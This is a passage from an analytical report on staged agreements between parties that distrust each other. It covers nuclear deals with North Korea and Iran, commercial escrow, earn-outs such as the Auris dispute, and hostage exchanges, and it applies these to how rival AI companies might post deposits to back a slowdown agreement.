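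Both sides caused delays. Republicans won control of Congress weeks after the signing and were reluctant to pay for the oil, which often arrived late. The United States had promised to start reducing trade barriers within three months but kept most of its restrictions until 2000. North Korea sent a submarine carrying commandos into South Korean waters in 1996 and fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. South Korea and Japan were paying for most of the construction, and Japan temporarily suspended its support after the launch. North Korea also refused to let inspectors start investigating its past plutonium production early, although the IAEA expected the work to take three or four years.

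In October 2002 American officials told North Korea that they knew it had a secret programme to enrich uranium, which would give it a second route to a bomb. They said the North Koreans admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The freeze covered only plutonium facilities, but the American non-profit NTI notes that North Korea had also promised to take steps to implement its declaration with South Korea on a nuclear-free peninsula, and that declaration banned enrichment. So North Korea was probably breaking a promise that nobody was checking.

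The consortium stopped the oil shipments. By February 2003 North Korea had expelled the inspectors, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. China, South Korea and Russia criticized the Bush administration for refusing to negotiate directly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The administration had good reason to object to the uranium programme, but stopping the oil was a large penalty that also put the plutonium freeze at risk. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, had been under inspection at Yongbyon. The uranium programme was probably years from producing a bomb. Schelling's advice to answer partial breaches with partial penalties would have suited this case.

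### Action for action

In 2003 the two Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia began the Six-Party Talks. On 19 September 2005 North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes, and the six governments agreed to proceed "action for action", with each step conditional on a matching one.

Four days earlier, however, the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. American officials described this as law enforcement, separate from the talks. North Korea treated it as a hostile act, stayed away from the talks for about a year and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

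A new deal in February 2007 divided the work into smaller parts. North Korea would shut down Yongbyon within 60 days and receive 50,000 tons of fuel oil. It would then disable the site and declare all its nuclear programmes, in return for aid worth another 950,000 tons of oil. But North Korea would not start until it had the $25 million, and commercial banks were afraid to handle the money. The transfer went through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank in June, and the reactor closed in July, three months late.

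On 26 June 2008 North Korea submitted its nuclear declaration, which didn't say how many weapons it had. The next day it blew up the Yongbyon cooling tower in front of television cameras. The United States wanted a written verification protocol that would let inspectors take samples, because nuclear waste can reveal how much plutonium a plant has extracted, a question unresolved since 1992. In October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, saying that the two sides had agreed on how to verify the declaration. In December North Korea refused to put sampling in writing. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second weapon in May.

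### Iran's instalments

Iran's interim deal of November 2013 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China used much smaller steps. For six months Iran would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent, and it would dilute half of its uranium already enriched to 20 per cent, according to the text in the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*. It also agreed to make no further advances at its two main enrichment plants or at its unfinished Arak reactor, which could have produced plutonium.

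In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own oil revenue that sanctions had frozen in foreign banks. The money came in eight instalments between February and July 2014. Six were worth $550 million each. The other two, worth $450 million each, depended on inspectors confirming that Iran had diluted half, and later all, of the agreed amount of enriched uranium. The largest instalment was about 13 per cent of the total, so neither side risked much by continuing.

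The deal survived even though Iran finished a uranium conversion plant about five months late. Iran was supposed to use the plant to turn newly enriched uranium into a powder that is harder to enrich further. Between January and May, its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent grew from about 7,600 to 8,475 kilograms, according to *Section 2* of the Arms Control Association's guide to the talks. Inspectors had measured the excess, and the other governments could still withhold later payments if Iran failed to deal with it. They extended the deal and kept paying while negotiating a permanent one.

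The agreement of July 2015, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, required Iran to do most of its part first. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. Inspectors confirmed this on 16 January 2016, and the other side lifted most nuclear sanctions that day, giving Iran access to more than $50 billion by the US Treasury's estimate. This single exchange was much larger than the instalments the parties had traded over the previous two years.

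If Iran cheated, any other party to the nuclear deal could bring back United Nations sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Iran had no comparable penalty to use if the United States broke the deal, and could only respond by rebuilding its nuclear programme.

President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, though in 2016 it had twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a reactor material. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

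Iran kept to the limits for another year while European governments tried to protect its trade. From May 2019 it announced a new breach about every 60 days. It exceeded its uranium limit of 300 kilograms, enriched above the permitted 3.67 per cent, developed better centrifuges and resumed enrichment at its underground plant at Fordow. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on centrifuge numbers. Iranian officials said they would reverse these steps if Iran got the promised economic benefits. This was roughly the graduated retaliation that Schelling recommended, but it did not work. The United States added sanctions, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and reduced inspectors' access.

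### Two wars and a memorandum

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined in later. Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In August Britain, France and Germany started the process that restored UN sanctions in September. When the IAEA's board passed a resolution in November urging Iran to cooperate, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

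American and Iranian negotiators met again in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Officials who knew Iran's proposal said it included a multi-year pause in enrichment and broad IAEA oversight, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. Less than 48 hours later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

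Fighting resumed about two weeks after the two governments announced the memorandum, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). In July, American forces bombed Iran for 13 consecutive nights. Trump said the memorandum had been "built to test" Iran and that Iran had failed, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States had violated it (Xinhua, *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires*, 2026). A trial step can reveal a rival's intentions only if both sides can tell who broke it, and the United States and Iran disagreed about who had.

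The 60 days ended on 17 August without a deal. An Iranian naval commander quoted in Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) said the Strait of Hormuz, an important route for oil tankers, was still closed in early December. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025 and that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. After 13 years of staged deals, the two governments are again discussing how to begin. According to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), Araghchi said that Iran did not trust the United States, which could earn its trust either by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking confidence-building measures that would allow technical talks on those demands.

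### Hard questions left until last

In all these deals, negotiators postponed the hardest question. With North Korea, that was what to do about the plutonium and weapons it already had. In 2015 it was how much uranium Iran could enrich after the limits expired, and in 2026 it was whether Iran could enrich at all. *The Peace That Was Not One*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warned that deferring "the hardest questions" in the memorandum could entrench the crisis.

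Negotiators have good reason to postpone these questions, since demanding answers at the start might prevent any deal. But postponing them leaves the riskiest step for last, when cheating is hardest to deter. North Korea had little to gain by revealing its plutonium history unless it expected the other side to keep its promises afterward.

Negotiators can postpone the main questions and still reach an agreement. The 2013 deal also left them for later, and the parties reached the 2015 agreement. Iran received money only while the talks continued, and the other governments got a freeze that inspectors could check. The 2026 memorandum had no comparable routine of small, inspected exchanges.

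### Steps that one side could undo more easily

The table compares some of the main steps by how easily a government could reverse them.

| Step | Taken by | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing Yongbyon, 1994 | North Korea | About two months to restart the reactor after expelling inspectors |
| Supplying fuel oil, 1995–2002 | United States and partners | They could stop new shipments but not recover the oil |
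| Demolishing the cooling tower, 2008 | North Korea | Another way to cool the reactor, which was running again by 2013 |
| Removing North Korea from the terrorism list, 2008 | United States | An administrative decision, taken in 2017 |
| Shipping out 11 tonnes of uranium, 2015 | Iran | Years of new enrichment |
| Lifting sanctions, 2016 | United States | A presidential decision, with up to 180 days for companies to comply |

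Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea was in the safer position because it could use the oil and restart the reactor later. In 2016 the United States was safer, because it could restore sanctions much faster than Iran could replace its uranium. The 2026 memorandum favoured Iran at first. Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026) points out that the United States lifted restrictions on Iranian oil exports immediately, while much of what Iran had promised remained "impossibly vague".

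A government that gives up its whole nuclear programme takes the greatest risk, because it loses its means of retaliating if the other side breaks its promises. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the bargain had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. The war made any later promise of security harder to believe. It cannot explain the earlier failures, because North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons before the war and had other reasons to keep its arsenal.

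### Activities outside the agreement

Several disputes began over issues that the negotiators had left out or described loosely. Inspectors at Yongbyon were not looking for uranium enrichment elsewhere, and the "action for action" formula left open whether the US Treasury could act against a bank. The 2015 agreement with Iran did not cover the missiles that Trump later complained about.

A wider agreement might have prevented some of these disputes, but it would have been harder to reach. Iran would probably not have accepted limits on its missiles in return for the same concessions. Clearer wording is easier to agree on. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that in the June memorandum Iran promised to maintain the "status quo" of its nuclear programme, but nobody had defined the term. Iran could dig out buried uranium and call this a safety measure, while the United States would call it a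 violation. Carnegie adds that Iran's 2003 agreement with European governments collapsed in less than a year because of a disagreement over terms.

### Late delivery

When one side delays, the other has to guess why. The new reactors promised to North Korea were years behind schedule when American officials raised the uranium programme in 2002. North Korea could reasonably suspect that it would never get them, and the United States could suspect that North Korea had never meant to give up the bomb. North Korea seems to have started seeking enrichment technology in the 1990s, while the plutonium freeze was working. That timing is consistent either with cheating all along or with wanting insurance against an American breach.

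The delay to Iran's conversion plant did much less damage than the delay to North Korea's reactors. The plant was one small part of a six-month deal, and everyone could see how much uranium was waiting to be converted. Reactors are harder to deliver in stages than money or oil. A reactor takes years to build and is of no use until it is finished, so North Korea could not judge American good faith from a partly built one.

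### A new government

The American withdrawal in 2018 is the clearest single cause of the Iran deal's collapse, because inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. The Senate had not ratified the 2015 agreement as a treaty, so a new president could leave it on his own authority. When the Biden administration tried to revive it in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave it. Biden could not give one, though other disputes also held up the talks.

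Smaller steps would have limited what Iran had already given up by 2018, but they would not have made Trump want the agreement. US aims had changed with the president. A ratified treaty would have been politically harder to leave, but the United States has left ratified treaties too, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. An exchange that takes ten or fifteen years has to survive several elections, which is a reason to make each step worthwhile even if no later step follows.

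The change of government in 2001 probably mattered as well. George W. Bush's officials were more hostile to the Agreed Framework than Clinton's had been, and some were glad of a reason to end it. But they also had evidence of a secret enrichment programme. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large enrichment plant at Yongbyon, so the suspicion was broadly right, even if officials in 2002 overestimated how far the work had gone.

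### Did the deals buy useful time?

A failed deal may still have been worth making. For eight years North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon. Its working reactor could produce about 6 kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, so the freeze prevented about eight bombs' worth. It may have prevented far more by stopping work on two larger, unfinished reactors. The CIA told Congress in November 2002 that these could together have produced about 275 kilograms a year, enough for around 50 bombs, although completing them would still take several years. North Korea could restart the small reactor in two months, but it never finished the larger ones, which had deteriorated during the freeze.

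For Iran, the usual measure is "breakout time", the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. ECFR's *The Iran nuclear deal*, an explainer from a European think tank, puts breakout time before the 2015 agreement at two to three months. The Obama administration estimated that the agreement raised this to about a year. In February 2023, almost five years after the United States withdrew, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that breakout time was about 12 days.

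These figures matter because of detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery. If inspectors need a month to notice, a one-year breakout leaves other governments 11 months to respond, and a two-month breakout leaves them one month. With a 12-day breakout, Iran could have the material for a bomb before anyone knew, though building a working weapon would take longer.

Critics reply that the deals also gave both countries time and money. North Korea worked on enrichment while its plutonium plants were idle, and Iran could wait for the 2015 limits to expire. Whether the delay was a gain depends on what would have happened without the deals, which nobody knows. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered attacking Yongbyon, which might have stopped plutonium production but could also have started a war that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

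A deal that delays a weapons program is easiest to justify when each year's payment brings a benefit that same year. By 2002 the United States had spent about $400 million on the consortium, mostly on oil, and in return Yongbyon had produced no new plutonium for eight years. That looks like a good price even though North Korea later built the bomb. South Korea and Japan did worse, because they had paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion spent on two reactors that never produced electricity.

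## How do escrow and milestone payments work between parties that distrust each other?

Companies that do not trust each other also trade in stages, but unlike the United States and North Korea, they can place the money in escrow with a neutral third party and take disputes to court. Two pairs of hostile governments have also used escrow.

### A commercial escrow from deposit to default

Suppose a factory orders a custom machine for $1 million from a supplier it has never dealt with. If the factory pays first, the supplier may disappear. If the supplier delivers first, the factory may not pay. An escrow lets them proceed in this order:

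1. The factory deposits the $1 million with an escrow agent, often a bank or a law firm. The supplier starts work once the agent confirms that it has the money.
2. The two sides agree on a release condition, for example that the machine must make 500 parts an hour for a full day.
3. Someone certifies that the machine has passed. This could be the factory, an independent engineer or, in the automated escrow that some software agents use, a program.
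4. If the factory objects, the agent keeps the money until the two sides settle or an arbitrator decides. The agent does not judge the quarrel itself.
5. If the supplier misses the final deadline, the agent returns the money to the factory.

A dishonest factory can still gain by claiming that a working machine failed the test. If arbitration would cost the supplier $100,000 in fees and delay, the supplier would settle for anything above $900,000. The factory might therefore extract up to $100,000 by lying, but without escrow it could have kept the whole million. Escrow reduces the gain from cheating to roughly what a dispute would cost the other side.

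The supplier also takes a risk while it builds the machine, because other buyers may not want it. Milestone payments reduce that risk. The escrow agent might release $200,000 when an engineer approves the design, $300,000 when the frame is finished and the rest after the final test.

Escrow is routine in company sales. Buyers usually discover hidden debts or lawsuits only after taking over, so they want part of the price kept back for a while. Either a third party holds that money in escrow or the buyer keeps it, which is called a holdback. SRS Acquiom, which provides escrow services, reported that 93 per cent of the 2022 deals it studied had at least one escrow or holdback. The median amount was 10 per cent of the price, or 2.5 per cent where the parties had also bought insurance against false statements by the seller.

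Exporters often use a letter of credit instead. The buyer's bank promises to pay the exporter when it receives specified documents, such as an invoice and a shipping company's receipt for the goods. The bank checks only the documents, so it can decide within days, but a dishonest seller can present false ones. In a 1941 New York case, a seller in India had shipped cow hair and rubbish but presented documents describing bristles. The court allowed the buyer to stop payment because of the fraud. If the buyer has only an ordinary complaint about quality, the bank must pay and the buyer must sue afterwards.

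Source-code escrow protects a customer who depends on another company's software. The supplier deposits the source code, the version that programmers can read and change, with an escrow agent. The agent gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A supplier could deposit an old or incomplete copy, so careful customers pay the agent to build the program from the deposit and check that it runs.

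### Staged venture finance

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, usually know less about a company than its founders do. Suppose a start-up needs $10 million and has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, the investor's share will be worth $30 million. An investor who pays everything at once spends $10 million for an expected $9 million. But if a first payment of $2 million is enough to find out whether the product works, the investor can pay the other $8 million only if it does. This lowers the expected cost to $4.4 million, which makes the investment attractive.

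Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 financings of 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms. In about 15 per cent of the financings, the investors paid only part of the promised money at the start and tied the rest to later results or actions. In two, they paid 5 per cent at first. Nearly 73 per cent of the financings had a condition of some kind, or about 53 per cent if we exclude clauses that only required the founder to stay.

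The investors mostly staged their money through repeated rounds of funding. The 119 companies had completed 358 rounds by May 1999, about three each. The two sides renegotiate the price in each new round, whereas a milestone payment follows terms fixed at the start. New rounds let an investor respond to whatever has happened, but also let it demand a harsh price from a founder who has run out of money. Rivals who agree on only one step at a time face the same risk, because whoever is more exposed after the first step will have less bargaining power over the second.

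Many of the conditions were easy to check. For example, investors released money when a company obtained a patent, completed clinical tests or hired a chief executive. Other conditions depended on one side's judgement. In one financing, the investors could demand their money back until the company hired a chief executive they found acceptable. Some penalties shifted control instead of money, giving investors a majority of the votes or board seats if profits or net worth fell below an agreed level.

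In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research spending. An investor can sell a failed company's factory but can recover little from its failed research. AI companies' most valuable assets are hard to see from outside, so an agreement between them would probably need frequent checks too.

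Venture finance is still an easier problem than a race between rivals. An investor who stops paying loses what it has already invested, and the founder can't use that money to put the investor out of business.

### Earn-outs, and who controls the milestone

An earn-out is a part of a company's sale price that the buyer pays later, if the company reaches agreed targets. It can make a deal possible when the two sides disagree about the company's future. Suppose a seller wants at least 100 for a company with an unfinished product, and the buyer will pay no more than 80. The seller thinks the product has an 80 per cent chance of reaching the market on time, and the buyer thinks 30 per cent. If the buyer pays 60 now and promises another 50 for an on-time launch, both accept, because the seller expects to receive 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 100 and the buyer expects to pay 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 75.

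But after the sale, the buyer runs the company. If launching the product a month late would cost the buyer 10 in lost sales but save it the payment of 50, it gains 40 by missing the deadline. The seller can no longer do anything to meet the target.

Earn-outs have become more common anyway. S&P Global (2025) reported that private equity and venture capital funds sold companies for $51.32 billion in deals with earn-outs in the year to October 2025, more than in any full year since at least 2018. According to SRS Acquiom's *M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends* (2026), 24 per cent of private-company sales in 2025 included an earn-out, compared with 17 per cent from 2014 to 2022. These figures exclude the life sciences, where most deals include earn-outs.

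The sellers usually receive much less than the maximum:

| | Other industries | Life sciences |
|---|---|---|
| What SRS Acquiom counted | 100 deals closed from 2021 to mid-2024 | Milestones already due, from nearly 350 deals since 2008 |
| Share that paid anything | 59 per cent of deals | 22 per cent of milestones |
| Share of the maximum money paid | 21 per cent | 19 per cent |

Milestones can be missed even when the buyer is honest, so these figures do not show that buyers cheat four times in five. In the example above, an honest buyer whose forecast was right would pay the extra 50 only 30 per cent of the time. Sellers are often optimistic, and many medical products fail in testing. The data do not distinguish bad luck from sabotage, and often the seller can't tell which it was.

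The largest recent dispute began when Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019. J&J paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones. Eight required clearances from the US Food and Drug Administration, and two depended on sales. None was achieved, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026).

Auris's managers worried that J&J would set their robot, iPlatform, against Verb, a competing robot that J&J was developing. They therefore insisted on a clause that required J&J to put as much effort into the Auris robots as it usually put into "priority medical device products" of similar potential, and that barred it from acting with the intention of avoiding a payment. But the clause let J&J take account of ten factors, including expected profit and the difficulty of getting clearance. The trial court found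 that J&J had made iPlatform compete with Verb and then combined the two projects, which ruined iPlatform's timetable. In 2024 the court awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion.

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of that decision in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The judges rejected J&J's argument that the clause left it free to give the robots lower priority for business reasons, holding that the word "priority" ruled this out. They also upheld a finding of fraud over a $100 million milestone for treating lung tumours. J&J's chief executive had told Auris that this payment was highly certain. Ten days earlier, J&J's deal team had learned that a patient had died in a related study and that the FDA was investigating.

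The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on the first milestone. Under the contract, J&J owed $400 million if the FDA cleared iPlatform through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA then closed that route for iPlatform's first use and required a slower one. The trial court had ruled that J&J had to try the slower route, because neither side had foreseen the change. The Supreme Court held that experienced companies could have foreseen it and that the contract left the risk with Auris's shareholders. About $300 million of the original award concerned this milestone, according to Weinstein, Richter and colleagues in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*.

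The trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million on 26 January 2026. Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm, calls it the largest earn-out award in Delaware's history. The award is about a third of what the milestones could have paid and came seven years after the sale.

In many of these contracts, one side can influence whether a milestone is met, or the two sides interpret it differently, and the side that loses out has already done its part. A better contract can reduce the problem by choosing a milestone that neither side controls or by making the money due at once if the buyer abandons the project. But a milestone outside both sides' control can still fail for outside reasons, as happened when the FDA changed its policy. Auris's shareholders at least had a court that could force J&J to produce its internal documents, which governments that disagree about a milestone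 rarely have.

### Exchanging hostages

The economist Williamson studied how companies manage when courts are too slow or know too little. He called anything valuable that one side puts at risk to support its promise a "hostage". In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) argued that companies mostly make such commitments when they invest in something specialized and hard to reverse. A supplier that builds a plant for one customer has no good use for it if the customer leaves, so it may refuse to build unless the customer also has something to lose.

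In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) derives the condition that a hostage must be worth more to its giver than the gain from cheating. The same condition set the size of the bond in the ten-part swap.

Raub adds that a hostage can also be too large if an honest party might lose it through bad luck. Suppose there is a probability f that an honest side loses its bond by mistake, while a cheat always loses it. For a single step of the swap, which costs each side 6 and leaves it 4 better off if both are honest:

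- smallest bond that deters cheating = 6 / (1 − f)
- largest bond an honest side would risk = 4 / f

If f is 10 per cent, any bond between about 6.7 and 40 will work. If f is 40 per cent, only a bond of exactly 10 will work, and above 40 per cent no bond will. Better inspection therefore catches cheats and also makes honest parties willing to put more at risk.

The ideal hostage is something the giver values but the holder has no use for, because a holder who wants to keep it may falsely claim a breach. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally must send one to a rival as a hostage. He should send the one the rival would be less tempted to keep.

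A useless hostage does not compensate the victim of a breach. Raub notes that compensation has strongly affected trust in experiments, and in his model it matters more as the risk of bad luck grows. Two rivals therefore have to choose who receives a forfeited bond. If it goes to the injured side, that side is better protected but has a reason to make false accusations. Giving the money to a charity removes the profit from false accusations but leaves the injured side without compensation.

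The holder may also misjudge what the hostage is worth to the giver, a problem that Friedman discusses in *The Hostage Problem*. In 1152 King Stephen of England, besieging a castle, took the commander's young son, William Marshal, as a hostage for a truce. The father used the truce to strengthen the castle and sent word that he could make better sons. The arrangement failed because the father cared too little about his son and Stephen could not bring himself to kill the boy.

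Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, preferred arrangements in which both sides have something to lose. Two companies might each buy a specialized product from the other, so that walking away would endanger a company's own investment as well as its partner's. Neither has to hand over collateral that the other could simply keep. But in 1968 the US Justice Department called reciprocal buying an "economically unjustified business practice". Two AI companies that deliberately made themselves dependent on each other might face similar suspicion from competition authorities.

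### The Algiers Accords: money for people

Iranian revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran was still holding 52 Americans in January 1981. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Iran might keep the hostages if the United States released the money first, but would have nothing left to bargain with if it released the hostages first. The two governments would not negotiate directly, so Algeria acted as an intermediary. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out the commitments that each had separately accepted.

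On 20 January 1981 the United States transferred nearly $8 billion in Iranian cash, securities and gold to accounts at the Bank of England. The accounts were in the name of Algeria's central bank (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1986). The American hostages flew out of Iran that day. Once Algeria certified that they had left safely, its central bank had to order the release of the money.

Each side was protected against the other. Once the money was in London, the United States could not take it back simply because the hostages were free. Until Algeria certified their departure, either government could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. The money would then go back to the United States if Iran withdrew, or if the United States withdrew and the hostages had not left in time.

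The release condition was very clear. The Government of Algeria had to certify that 52 named people had left one country, and neither side could partly meet that condition. The exchange was also over within hours, so neither government had to rely on the other's good will for long.

Iran received only about $2.9 billion that day. Some $3.7 billion repaid loans from American and other banks, and about $1.4 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank claims. The two governments also set up a tribunal in The Hague to decide claims by American companies and citizens against Iran. To make sure the tribunal's awards could be paid, Iran had to build up a separate $1 billion security account and keep at least $500 million in it. The treaty text on Overheid.nl shows that Dutch law gives the banks that run the account immunity from lawsuits over it, so another creditor cannot use a court order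 against them to take the money.

This part of the arrangement lasted much longer and ran less smoothly. The tribunal has awarded American claimants more than $2 billion, and the account let it pay them without asking Iran for the money each time. But Iran let the balance fall below the minimum in late 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that this broke the agreement. The money already deposited worked as security, but adding more still depended on Iran's willingness to keep its promise.

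### The Lockerbie settlement: a milestone in someone else's hands

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Libya later agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, or $2.7 billion in total. In August 2003 the parties arranged for the money to go into an escrow account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland and be paid to the families in three parts.

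| Share | Release condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | The United Nations lifts its sanctions on Libya | Met in September 2003 |
| 40 per cent | The United States lifts its own sanctions | Met in September 2004 |
| 20 per cent | The United States removes Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism | Not met by the deadline at the end of 2004 |

The parties had already extended the deadline for the last part. When the new deadline passed, Libya took back about $536 million. The United States removed Libya from the list in 2006, but Libya said it no longer owed the money.

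Anyone could check the list to see whether this condition had been met. But the families had agreed to a condition that only the US government could meet, and the government had other concerns, including its investigation of an alleged Libyan plot to kill the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. The families lost $2 million for each victim because of a decision they did not control, much as Auris's shareholders lost the first milestone when the FDA changed its policy.

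They received it in the end because Libya wanted protection from lawsuits by other victims of terrorism, whom American courts were allowing to pursue Libyan assets. In 2008 Libya paid $1.5 billion into a fund for American victims, which covered the missing Lockerbie payments, and the United States restored Libya's legal immunity. This fits Schelling's advice to leave some business unfinished, because Libya still needed American cooperation after the escrow had run out.

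The Iranian instalments of 2014 avoided both weaknesses because each was small and the main conditions were quantities inspectors could measure. In the Lockerbie settlement, the final fifth of the money depended on a political decision being made by a set date.

### What could AI rivals deposit?

Two AI companies that agreed to slow down could each deposit something with a third party, and a company that raced would lose its deposit. The main candidates for the deposit differ in how well they meet Williamson's test and in whether the third party can return them.

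| Deposit | What a cheat would lose | Value to a rival | Can the holder return it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The bond | High if the rival receives it, none if a charity does | Yes, in full |
| Source code | Its secret methods | High | Only if nobody has read it |
| Model weights | Its exclusive use of the model | High | Only if nobody has copied it |
| Access to computing power | Future training and revenue | Low, unless the rival gets the chips | Yes, apart from the lost time |

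Money is the simplest thing to hold in escrow. Suppose a company could earn $20 billion by breaking an agreement and inspectors would catch half of all violations. To deter it, the bond would need to be at least $40 billion, which few companies could spare. Splitting the agreement into ten equal steps, as in the ten-part swap, and settling each before the next began would cut the bond to $4 billion. The bond should also be out of reach of the depositor's other creditors, as the Iranian account was. But no affordable bond would deter a company that expected to win the whole race with one violation, and a government that saw AI as a matter of survival might accept losing even a large bond.

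When an escrow agent returns a bond with interest, the depositor is back where it started, because money is worth the same after someone else has held it. But a secret loses value once others learn it. If a rival's engineers read a company's training code, handing back the file does not make them forget the methods in it, and nobody can prove that they kept no copy.

Raub recounts Schelling's example of a secret that works well as a hostage, meaning security for a promise. A kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess a crime to the kidnapper, so that each can ruin the other. The confession can never be taken back, which suits a promise to stay silent for life. A secret would be poor security for a company's promise of a six-month slowdown, because the company would still be exposed after the six months ended.

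Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company that deposits its weights keeps its own copy, so it loses little unless the third party releases them. The only penalty is therefore their release, which would help the rival and might give many other people dangerous abilities. A responsible third party might refuse to carry out the penalty, as King Stephen did, and a company that expected this would not be deterred. The deposited weights also lose value quickly, since a newer model can make an old one nearly worthless within months.

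Encryption can at least keep a deposit sealed. The company could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five custodians, so that opening the file would take at least three of them. If the agreement ended well, the custodians would delete their parts without anyone having seen the model. Both sides would have to trust that at least three had done so. They would also need to know that the file held the right model. Someone could test this as source-code escrow agents do, by running the deposited model in a secure room and comparing its answers with those of the company's current model.

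These deposits make more sense as insurance than as penalties. A government might want a company's code or weights to remain available if the company collapsed, just as a software customer wants its vendor's source code. The escrow agent would then release them to a designated caretaker, not a competitor.

Access to computing power is closer to money. AI companies train and run their models on large numbers of specialized chips, many of them rented from other firms. A company could agree that its cloud provider would cut off a fixed share of those chips for 30 days if an independent inspector certified a breach. The company could use all its chips as long as it kept its word, so it would lose almost nothing by offering this hostage. The penalty could be small for a small breach, as Schelling recommended, and the provider could reverse a mistaken penalty by restoring access and adding extra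 time. However, the provider might own part of the company or compete with it. A company that owned its data centres would have to give someone else the power to switch them off.

The companies would have to write a release condition that avoids the Auris problem, whatever they deposit. A condition such as "when the new model is safe" would lead to years of argument, and each company would want to run the tests itself. "When the inspectors have entered all six data centres" is easier to certify, though it is weaker evidence of safety. The companies could tie the first releases to plain events like this and leave harder judgements to an arbitrator they had both chosen in advance.

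The companies would also have to decide what happens if the deadline passes before anyone can certify the result. If the deposits are returned automatically, a cheat gains by stalling the inspectors, but if the holder automatically keeps them, a rival may gain by obstructing the certificate. The companies could instead extend the deadline by one day for each day a dispute lasts, and charge the cost of the delay to whichever side the arbitrator finds responsible.

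## What had rival AI companies promised or shared before autumn 2026?

AI companies posted no bond for the safety promises they made before autumn 2026, so a company that broke one risked mainly its reputation. Some of the promises also depended on what rivals did. Such a condition can increase restraint if a company promises to be more careful once its rivals are, or reduce it if the company keeps the right to be less careful when a rival is.

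### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

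This would be a large concession, and OpenAI asked for nothing in return. A careful company that believed the promise would have less reason to take safety risks to stay ahead. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and rivals usually keep their progress secret. The Charter also has no rule for two companies that are both about two years away. That case had become plausible by 2026. The American think tank IFP reports that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research will be fully automated by 2028.

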